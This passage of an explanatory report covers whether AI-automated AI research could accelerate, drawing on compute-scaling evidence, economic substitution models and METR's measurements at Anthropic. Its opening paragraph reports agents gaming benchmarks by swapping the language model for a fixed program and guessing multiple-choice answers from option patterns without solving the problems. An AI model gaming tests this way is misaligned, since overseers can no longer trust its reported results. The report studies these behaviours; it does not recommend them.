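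On two of the benchmarks, the agents found shortcuts. One benchmark consists of household tasks in a text-based game. In almost every run, the agent replaced the language model with a fixed program that solved nearly all the tasks. The other is a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. In most runs, the agent worked out some of the answers from the pattern of the answer options, without solving the problems. The agents found these shortcuts about as often with $5 as with $25, so the extra money could improve the results little. The budgets also differed only fivefold, so we can infer little from them about what $1,000 would do.

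*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a comparison between single coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens and repeated independent attempts. The single sessions improved faster at first but fell behind as they got longer, so splitting a fixed budget across several shorter sessions could produce better results. Agents can also stall in long sessions. In one of the paper's own runs, on a GPU kernel, they kept declaring their candidates optimal and waiting, despite prompts to continue.

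A larger budget can still make a different kind of project possible. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000, including GPU rental, on post-training a base model with 4 billion weights, and a $25 budget would not have covered the training runs. The resulting model scored 48.2 on a held-out set of tests, slightly above the 47.9 scored by the developer's own post-trained version.

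RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) showed that whether agents or human experts do better depends on the time budget. The best agents, which used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, of which only the best counted. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, but most of those solutions did not improve on the starting code. The models are long out of date, but the finding that people overtook agents as the time budget grew led to a more general measure.

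### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The agent's budget covers its tokens and its experiments, so an agent that uses huge amounts of GPU time doesn't look cheap.

METR estimated the labor cost of speeding up training in the NanoGPT speedrun. It interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours in total and together made training 9.8 percent faster, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code, and raised these estimates because they were too low for the six records from the interviews. From both sources, METR estimated that a 1 percent speedup takes about 16 hours of work.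 At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

This price is probably too low. It leaves out the work behind any research papers contestants drew on, as well as much of their own thinking. One of the two contestants estimated spending about 500 hours on background thinking and discussion over a year. That adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. The price also leaves out GPUs, but each contestant had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them across all their records.

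Each of the six models in the test could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains were only noise. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300, and reached a final speedup of about 1.5 percent. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1 percent. At METR's price, a person would get a speedup of about 4 percent for $10,000.

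The newer models kept finding improvements as the budget rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling brought roughly the same gain, so going from $4,000 to $8,000 helped about as much as going from $500 to $1,000. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them faster and more cheaply than a person, but a second agent of the same kind finds no apples left there.

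METR expects that a better harness would lower the cost of experiments without changing the horizon much, because the agents would reach the same final speedup sooner and then stall. The assumed human price matters far more:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

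If human progress costs $10,000 per 1 percent, Opus 4.8 was still ahead of people when its budget ran out. That price could plausibly be off by a factor of ten, so the dollar figures are less informative than the large gap between the older and newer models.

The horizons also include changes that the contest might not accept. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's speedup were worth merging, and described the changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs". Some, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was almost low enough, depended on the exact target.

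The measure covers only agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much a person with an agent could do. It also stops working once agents no longer fall behind at any budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the newest models could change the results. Claude Fable 5's week of steady gains on the speedrun's optimizer track suggests the same, although that track is scored differently and METR has not published a human price for it.

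### Why large tests cost so much

A speedrun candidate trains in under two minutes, but a change to a large model may need a test on a large model. The number of operations needed to train a language model is approximately

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, or weights, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The factor of 6 arises because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weights.

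Developers usually increase the data along with the model, since a large model trained on little text makes poor use of its size. If both grow a hundredfold, the compute grows by a factor of $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$, so one test at the larger size takes as much compute as 10,000 at the smaller one. For example, training a model with 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens takes about 1.3 hours on an H100 that runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. Training a model with 12.4 billion weights on 250 billion tokens would take almost a year and a half on the same chip.

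A self-improvement loop can therefore save a lot of compute by testing ideas on small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The savings depend on whether results from small models also hold for large ones.

### Which small findings carry over

Optimizers are among the most studied improvements, but the evidence is mixed on whether their speedups persist as models grow. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that optimizers like Muon were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, at 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that the speedup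 stayed close to 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when they used a formula to adjust settings such as the learning rate as the model grew. The speedup quickly disappeared when they scaled the settings incorrectly.

So a good idea can appear to fail at scale when the only problem is its settings. These comparisons are also very sensitive to small errors, because loss falls slowly with extra compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in the compute needed. Stopping tests early to save money can also give misleading results. Wen and colleagues saw two optimizers swap rank late in training, as the learning rate fell.

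Poor tuning can also make experiments on small models misleading. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million weights with randomly chosen settings and tried to predict the loss of larger ones. They found no usable trend with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, a visible trend with 64, and an accurate one with 256. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of the random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A loop that tries each new idea once on a tiny model may therefore mostly measure how well the old settings suit that idea. Even with good tuning, they could predict reliably only about one order of magnitude beyond the models they had trained. Their method also assumes that the training data stays the same.

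Most established improvements seem to help about equally at every size researchers have tested. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this for changes such as better normalisation, but not for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. That figure relies on extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million weights. If it is roughly right, small tests measure routine improvements well but underrate the rare ones that matter most.

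The speedrun's improvements fit the routine pattern. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports similar gains for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, though slightly larger gains for the smaller model. But some tricks may work only at one size, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, doesn't expect all of them to scale.

Agents may not notice when a finding stops holding. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers, first with 5.8 million weights and 10 categories of image, then with 22 million weights and 100 categories. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the first phase but raised it by 0.77 in the second. The agent carried its old settings over without comment and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The data changed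 along with the model, so model size may not have caused the reversal, but the same thing could happen whenever a loop moves to a bigger model.

Choices of training data carry over only roughly from small models to larger ones. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the two best recipes at 1.5 billion weights were still the best two at 7 billion, but in reverse order and almost tied. Differences between recipes were much larger on the small model, where another recipe was more than 5 points behind the top two. On the large model it was within 0.2 points of them. A loop that kept only the small model's top recipe would have lost almost nothing.

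*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small experiments alone can't establish that a result holds at scale. Part of the budget therefore has to go to larger runs. One way to divide it is to run 10,000 tests at a small size, repeat the best 100 at ten times that size, and run the single best at a hundred times the original size. Each stage costs the same, but the last has only one run, which leaves no budget to measure its seed noise or test the incumbent at the same size.

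## Economic models of whether compute stops the feedback

Large tests take so much compute that a company with an unlimited supply of AI researchers might have far more ideas than it could test. If AI could do all the research work at such a company while the number of chips stayed fixed, software progress might keep accelerating, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last. It might also speed up for a while and then slow down, or hardly speed up at all. The outcome depends mainly on how well research labour can replace compute and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

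### How well labour can replace compute

Economists often start with the Cobb–Douglas formula:

$$Y = L^{a}K^{1-a}.$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $L$ is research labour and $K$ is the compute available for experiments, each set to 1 today. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, determines how much labour matters. If $a = 0.55$ and compute stays fixed, ten times the labour makes progress $10^{0.55} \approx 3.5$ times as fast, and each further tenfold increase multiplies the pace by 3.5 again. In this model, fixed compute reduces the effect of extra labour but does not put a ceiling on the pace of progress.

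This is hard to believe in extreme cases, since a billion researchers who share one GPU can't test much. The CES formula (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows for a limit:

$$Y = \left[aL^{\rho} + (1-a)K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas.

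When $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, so with $K = 1$ the pace can never exceed $(1-a)^{1/\rho}$. The table shows how many times faster than today progress would be with $a = 0.5$.

| $\rho$ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
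| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The last four rows are fairly close together with ten times the labour but very far apart with a million times. A company could therefore see AI speed up its research roughly as Cobb–Douglas predicts and still be close to a ceiling.

### Ideas that get harder to find

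Progress can slow down even without a ceiling. Eth and Davidson show this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after enough papers the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the first doubling requires 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If the doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, the times would add up to 8 months, so the model predicts infinite progress by then.

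In the toy model, progress accelerates only if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last. Forethought, a research organisation, expresses this condition as $r > 1$, where $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of $r$ from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

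The toy model has no experiments, so compute can't hold it back. Under Cobb–Douglas, software that is twice as efficient doubles the AI labour but raises total research effort only by a factor of $2^a$. Progress then accelerates only if

$$a \times r > 1.$$

With $a = 0.55$, $r$ has to exceed 1.8, and the central estimate for image recognition is lower than that. The estimates may also be too high for this purpose. They measure research effort by the number of researchers, so they may attribute to researchers the progress that growing compute made possible.

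A ceiling on research effort rules out lasting acceleration unless ideas get easier to find, but it can still allow a large burst of progress. In one example, $r = 1$, so efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort, and the next doubling would take six months at today's effort. If effort stays at that level, efficiency triples in a year. If unlimited labour suddenly raises effort to a ceiling of 5.7 times today's level, efficiency grows about 12-fold in the first year, and with a ceiling of 32 times it grows 65-fold. In the second year it only roughly doubles in both cases, because effort can't rise further and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

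### What four companies' spending suggests

Researchers need to estimate the elasticity to find out which row of the table applies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate it for AI research. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

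The method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more of it per researcher, and the size of that shift reveals the elasticity of substitution. The estimate was 2.58, which means that companies used about six times as much compute per researcher when its relative price halved. That makes the two inputs strong substitutes, so fixed compute would impose no ceiling.

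Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, to reflect that researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models more than they need raw compute. They measured the number of these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. This time the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

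The same spending can support both results. Suppose the price of compute relative to wages halves, compute per researcher rises sixfold, and the largest training run becomes 12 times as big. If researchers need raw compute, their input became cheaper, and companies seem to have responded by buying much more of it. If they need full-size experiments, their input became six times as expensive relative to wages, and each researcher gets half as many. Because a sixfold price rise reduced use only by half, the implied elasticity is about 0.4.

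How well the two versions fit the data is a poor basis for choosing between them. The second version fits almost perfectly, but Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute and set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the regression largely predicts training compute from itself. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. The first version is also uncertain, because its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. The lower value would cap the pace at roughly 325 times today's (with $a = 0.5$).

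### Epoch's case for a bottleneck and Forethought's reply

Epoch AI lacked good data on AI research, so it used evidence from the rest of the economy, where labour and capital are often complements. A 2014 study put the elasticity of substitution between them in US manufacturing at 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch's argument that, if AI research is similar, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to $\rho \approx -0.4$, so unlimited labour could make progress at most about six times as fast.

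Forethought replies that the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research. Such studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms take time to reorganise around a plentiful input. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

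A more important objection is that compute is only a means of running experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow together, and the ceiling rises with them. Under Cobb–Douglas, research effort would double with each doubling of efficiency, so progress would accelerate whenever $r$ exceeded 1, as in the toy model.

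A sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that better software doesn't increase this number because companies use the savings to train more capable models. Forethought points out that the number has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down over that period, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

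That is good evidence against a strict need for full-size experiments, but it comes from a period when total compute was growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measurable efficiency gains depended on scale, so the past is a poor guide to a world with fixed chips. Lourie and colleagues could extrapolate reliably only about tenfold beyond the models they had trained. Small experiments can replace large ones to some extent, but nobody has shown that they can do so indefinitely.

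Forethought itself estimates that $\rho$ is between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it considers a maximum speedup below 10 implausible. Unlimited researchers could, for example, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low maximum. It also argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend heavily on compute. If large experiments are the bottleneck, researchers could work on data or harnesses instead.

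Forethought's note gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. In the example above, a fixed ceiling of 32 allowed only a 65-fold gain. A 100,000-fold gain would therefore need a much higher ceiling, or one that rises as experiments need less compute.

### How strong the loop has to be

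A newer model avoids having to choose between these formulas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much a more capable model adds to research, whatever the reason. Their nine authors include Whitfill and Wu. Progress accelerates without more chips or staff if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times u \times c > 1.$$

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is $g_A$, and the growth rate of research inputs (people, agent compute and experiment compute) is $g_R$. The number $c$ measures how much capability rises with efficiency, and $u$ measures how much research effort rises with capability. A compute bottleneck would show up as a low or falling $u$, because better models would add little if research still had to wait for experiments.

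Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each triple every year, so the first factor is 1. They put $c$ at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds $6.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 7$ points to the index. If a company's chips and staff stopped growing, those 7 points would have to roughly triple its research effort to keep up the pace, or increase it by about 15 percent per point.

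Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent a point, since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. At 9 percent a point, a 7-point gain would not double research effort, so progress would slow once the number of chips and staff stopped growing.

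The conclusion is less secure than it looks from the gap between 9 and 15 percent. The paper also lists a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. If research inputs grow tenfold a year instead, the threshold rises above 30 percent. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect recent points to have added more than earlier ones. In a note for METR, two of these researchers call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

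The paper's other way to estimate $u$ depends on the share of a company's research spending that goes to agent compute. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computation implies that one index point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more agent compute. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share. If the share is a tenth, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent. For each point to add 15 percent, the share would have to be at least half. No public data show the actual share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

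Fixed training compute might stop the loop even if experiments don't. As an extreme case, the paper considers a world in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $A = T = 10$, capability is 100. Improving the algorithms to 100 changes nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use them. Doubling the training compute to 20 then raises capability to 400. Real algorithms are less extreme, and researchers may have found ones suited to large scale because they expected ever more compute. With fixed chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

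An acceleration could also be partial. Suppose training and data preparation each account for half of the cost of a model, and AI can improve only training. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely efficient training would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve dominate.

### When better AI pays for more chips

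All of these models hold the number of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software, but better AI also earns money that can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback along with research in other sectors. In its simulation, fully automating software research, with 5 percent automation elsewhere, produces infinite growth within six years.

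The choice of formula also matters. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on a model of this kind, explains that the headline results assume a Cobb–Douglas production function, which rules out the possibility that tasks only people can do will hold back everything else. With such a bottleneck, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. For that to happen, automation has to remove bottlenecks faster than they tighten, and chip factories and power stations have to keep up with investment.

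### The time one round takes

A loop can be strong and still be slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of the boost that gets through} \times \text{boost to research}}{\text{rate at which research gets harder}}.$$

If $R$ is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle; otherwise, and short of exactly 1, the effect dies away. In the basic model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, extra compute speeds up progress without changing $R$, because the company goes round the loop faster but also reaches the harder problems sooner. Extra compute could change $R$ if it let more of each gain carry through to the next cycle, for example by clearing a queue of experiments. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that $R$ exceeds 1, and $R$ could pass 1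 without any visible change in a company's pace.

The delay $\tau$, from an improvement to its use in later research, sets a speed limit. However much research capacity a company has, the gains can't grow faster than at a rate of

$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}.$$

With $R = 1.5$ and a six-month delay, they double every ten months at best. Much of that delay may be the time needed to train and test a new model, which is hard to shorten when compute is fixed.

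The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related criticism of the economic models in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Infinite progress in finite time requires the time for each round to shrink towards zero. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating example, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, and the AI researchers would have to find, test and deploy the improvements in that time. Once rounds can't get shorter, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it no longer becomes infinite in finite time. Ord shows that the usual equations leave out this possibility because they allow only exponential growth, slower growth or a singularity. The distinction may matter little in practice, since a few very fast rounds could change a great deal.

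Chips can also limit which systems a company can run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* illustrates this with two capability levels, the higher of which needs 100 times as much compute as the lower. In one scenario, software progress alone would take about 12 years to get from the first level to the second, while available compute grows by 28 percent a year. If the company reaches the first level with eight times the compute it needs there, chips cause no delay. If it has only twice as much, it needs almost 16 years to get enough compute for the second level, so it reaches that level about four years later. These numbers are assumptions, not forecasts, but they show how a shortage might not appear until after a long period of fast progress.

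### Two sceptics

Lambert rejects the idea that AI research is a single activity that more labour can speed up. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and in post-training most of the difficulty lies in the last few percent of performance. As a company adds agents and compute, more of the agents' work is lost or repeated. Lambert therefore expects "lossy self-improvement", in which progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

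The agents that stalled in experiments by METR and by Cai and colleagues support this view. But losses alone don't prevent acceleration. If better AI would give $R = 3$ with no losses, the loop would still amplify gains after losing half of the boost, and would stop doing so only after losing more than two thirds. Lambert's argument holds only if the losses are that large or grow as AI improves. A narrow loop could also keep algorithms improving, although Cunningham and colleagues agree that it might not improve the model at other kinds of work.

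Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A central part of the argument is that steady progress already takes exponentially more resources. If research inputs have to triple every year for algorithms to keep improving at the same rate, AI that makes researchers twice as productive makes up for only part of one year's growth in inputs, which is too little to start an explosion.

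Naam's gap is much larger than the one between 9 and 15 percent, but it is not unreasonable. Cunningham and colleagues' second method gives the same gap of 5 to 10 if agent compute is a tenth of research spending. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 also suggests a weaker loop than Anthropic's staff reported. The workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, or about 2 to 4 percent per index point over the same 16 points.

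The main weakness of the argument is that the feedback it projects from is changing. Better models may add more to research per point than older ones did, and companies can shift compute from experiments to agents as agents become more useful. Naam also saw no signs of acceleration in September, but *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) has since reported METR's estimate that a year of Anthropic's benchmark gains would previously have taken two. One doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Naam acknowledges the possibility of being wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

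### An experiment that would measure the elasticity

The most direct test would randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive, so they also suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

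The survey could rule out the extreme result from Whitfill and Wu, in which extra researchers add nothing. It could hardly do more, because the formulas give similar answers for small changes, and managers can't guess precisely enough to tell them apart. With $a = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.41 under Cobb–Douglas, where there is no ceiling, and by 1.33 when $\rho = -1$ and the ceiling is 2.

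The cases are much easier to tell apart after a hundredfold increase in labour. Progress would become 10 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas, 6 times with $\rho = -0.2$, 3.9 times with $\rho = -0.4$ and 2 times with $\rho = -1$. A company could run this trial with agents, since it can run a hundred times as many of them but can't hire a hundred times as many researchers. It could give each group of agents 1, 10 or 100 units of agent compute and 1, 10 or 100 units of experiment compute, with several groups for each of the nine combinations. It would then score each group by how much compute the group's best recipe saves in training a larger model that none of the agents could test on.

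That final test would filter out improvements that work only on small models. The company should also repeat the whole comparison with larger target models while keeping the experiment compute fixed. If extra agents help less as the target grows, researchers need experiments close to full size, and Whitfill and Wu's second calculation is nearer the truth. If the benefit stays the same, their first calculation is nearer. Such a trial would measure only what more agents of today's quality can do, so the company would have to repeat it with each new model to learn whether smarter agents need fewer experiments.

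## Evidence from inside the AI companies

Economic models of AI research produce such different results partly because outsiders can't see how much AI companies' own agents speed up the companies' work. Between June and December 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each released some of this information. Their figures cover three quantities: how much code AI writes, how much faster researchers work, and how much faster models improve. AI can write much more of a company's code while the company's models improve only slightly faster.

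### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

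Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't save four years of research time.

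Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much faster researchers must be if they produce eight times as much code. Every model Kwa tried gave a speedup of more than 2 times from coding agents alone, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. The result depends on how much coding contributes to research. If we give code a weight of 0.4 and hold everything else fixed, research output rises by a factor of $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$. With a weight of 0.2, it rises by a factor of only 1.5. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

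In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that with a literal fourfold speedup, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely.

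Such surveys have a poor record. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in February to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". By October, staff were reporting in informal Slack emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

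Even with an accurate figure for personal speed, we wouldn't know how fast the models improve. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Suppose an experiment took two days to program and two days to run. If an agent makes the programming ten times as fast, the experiment takes 2.2 days instead of 4, so the researcher gets results only 1.8 times as fast. Running more experiments at once would help only if there are enough chips.

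These are the main figures for Anthropic:

| What increased | Factor | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 | Company records |
| Output per researcher with AI, March 2026 | about 4 | Staff survey |
| Speed at one's own work with AI, October 2026 | about 12 | Informal polls |
| Rate at which models improve, since October 2025 | 1.9 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |

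### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of an AI company's research so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

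METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The data included models that Anthropic never released. METR could date these models by when most employees got access to them, which is also when the models could start helping with research. Public release can come months later.

Since October 2025, the index has risen at 1.9 times its rate between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing also on non-public evidence, METR concludes overall that the factor is about 2, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Brinsa notes that most of the team, but not all, shared this conclusion.

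The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the way METR builds the index. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR includes models from all developers, the factor drops to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

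Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly during METR's starting period, before late 2025, which would make the later pace look better by comparison. And a near doubling can have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR's starting period falls almost entirely after that change, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one, but it could also come from a new way of training models.

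METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This was a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

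### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not reveal the redacted material, so readers have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

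The redactions also limit what we can learn from the report about compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Most economists worry about experiment compute as a bottleneck, so this finding is important if it is right. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Without that analysis, we can't tell whether experiment compute was plentiful or merely not scarce enough to stop the acceleration within a year. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this, because a company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster.

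METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion.

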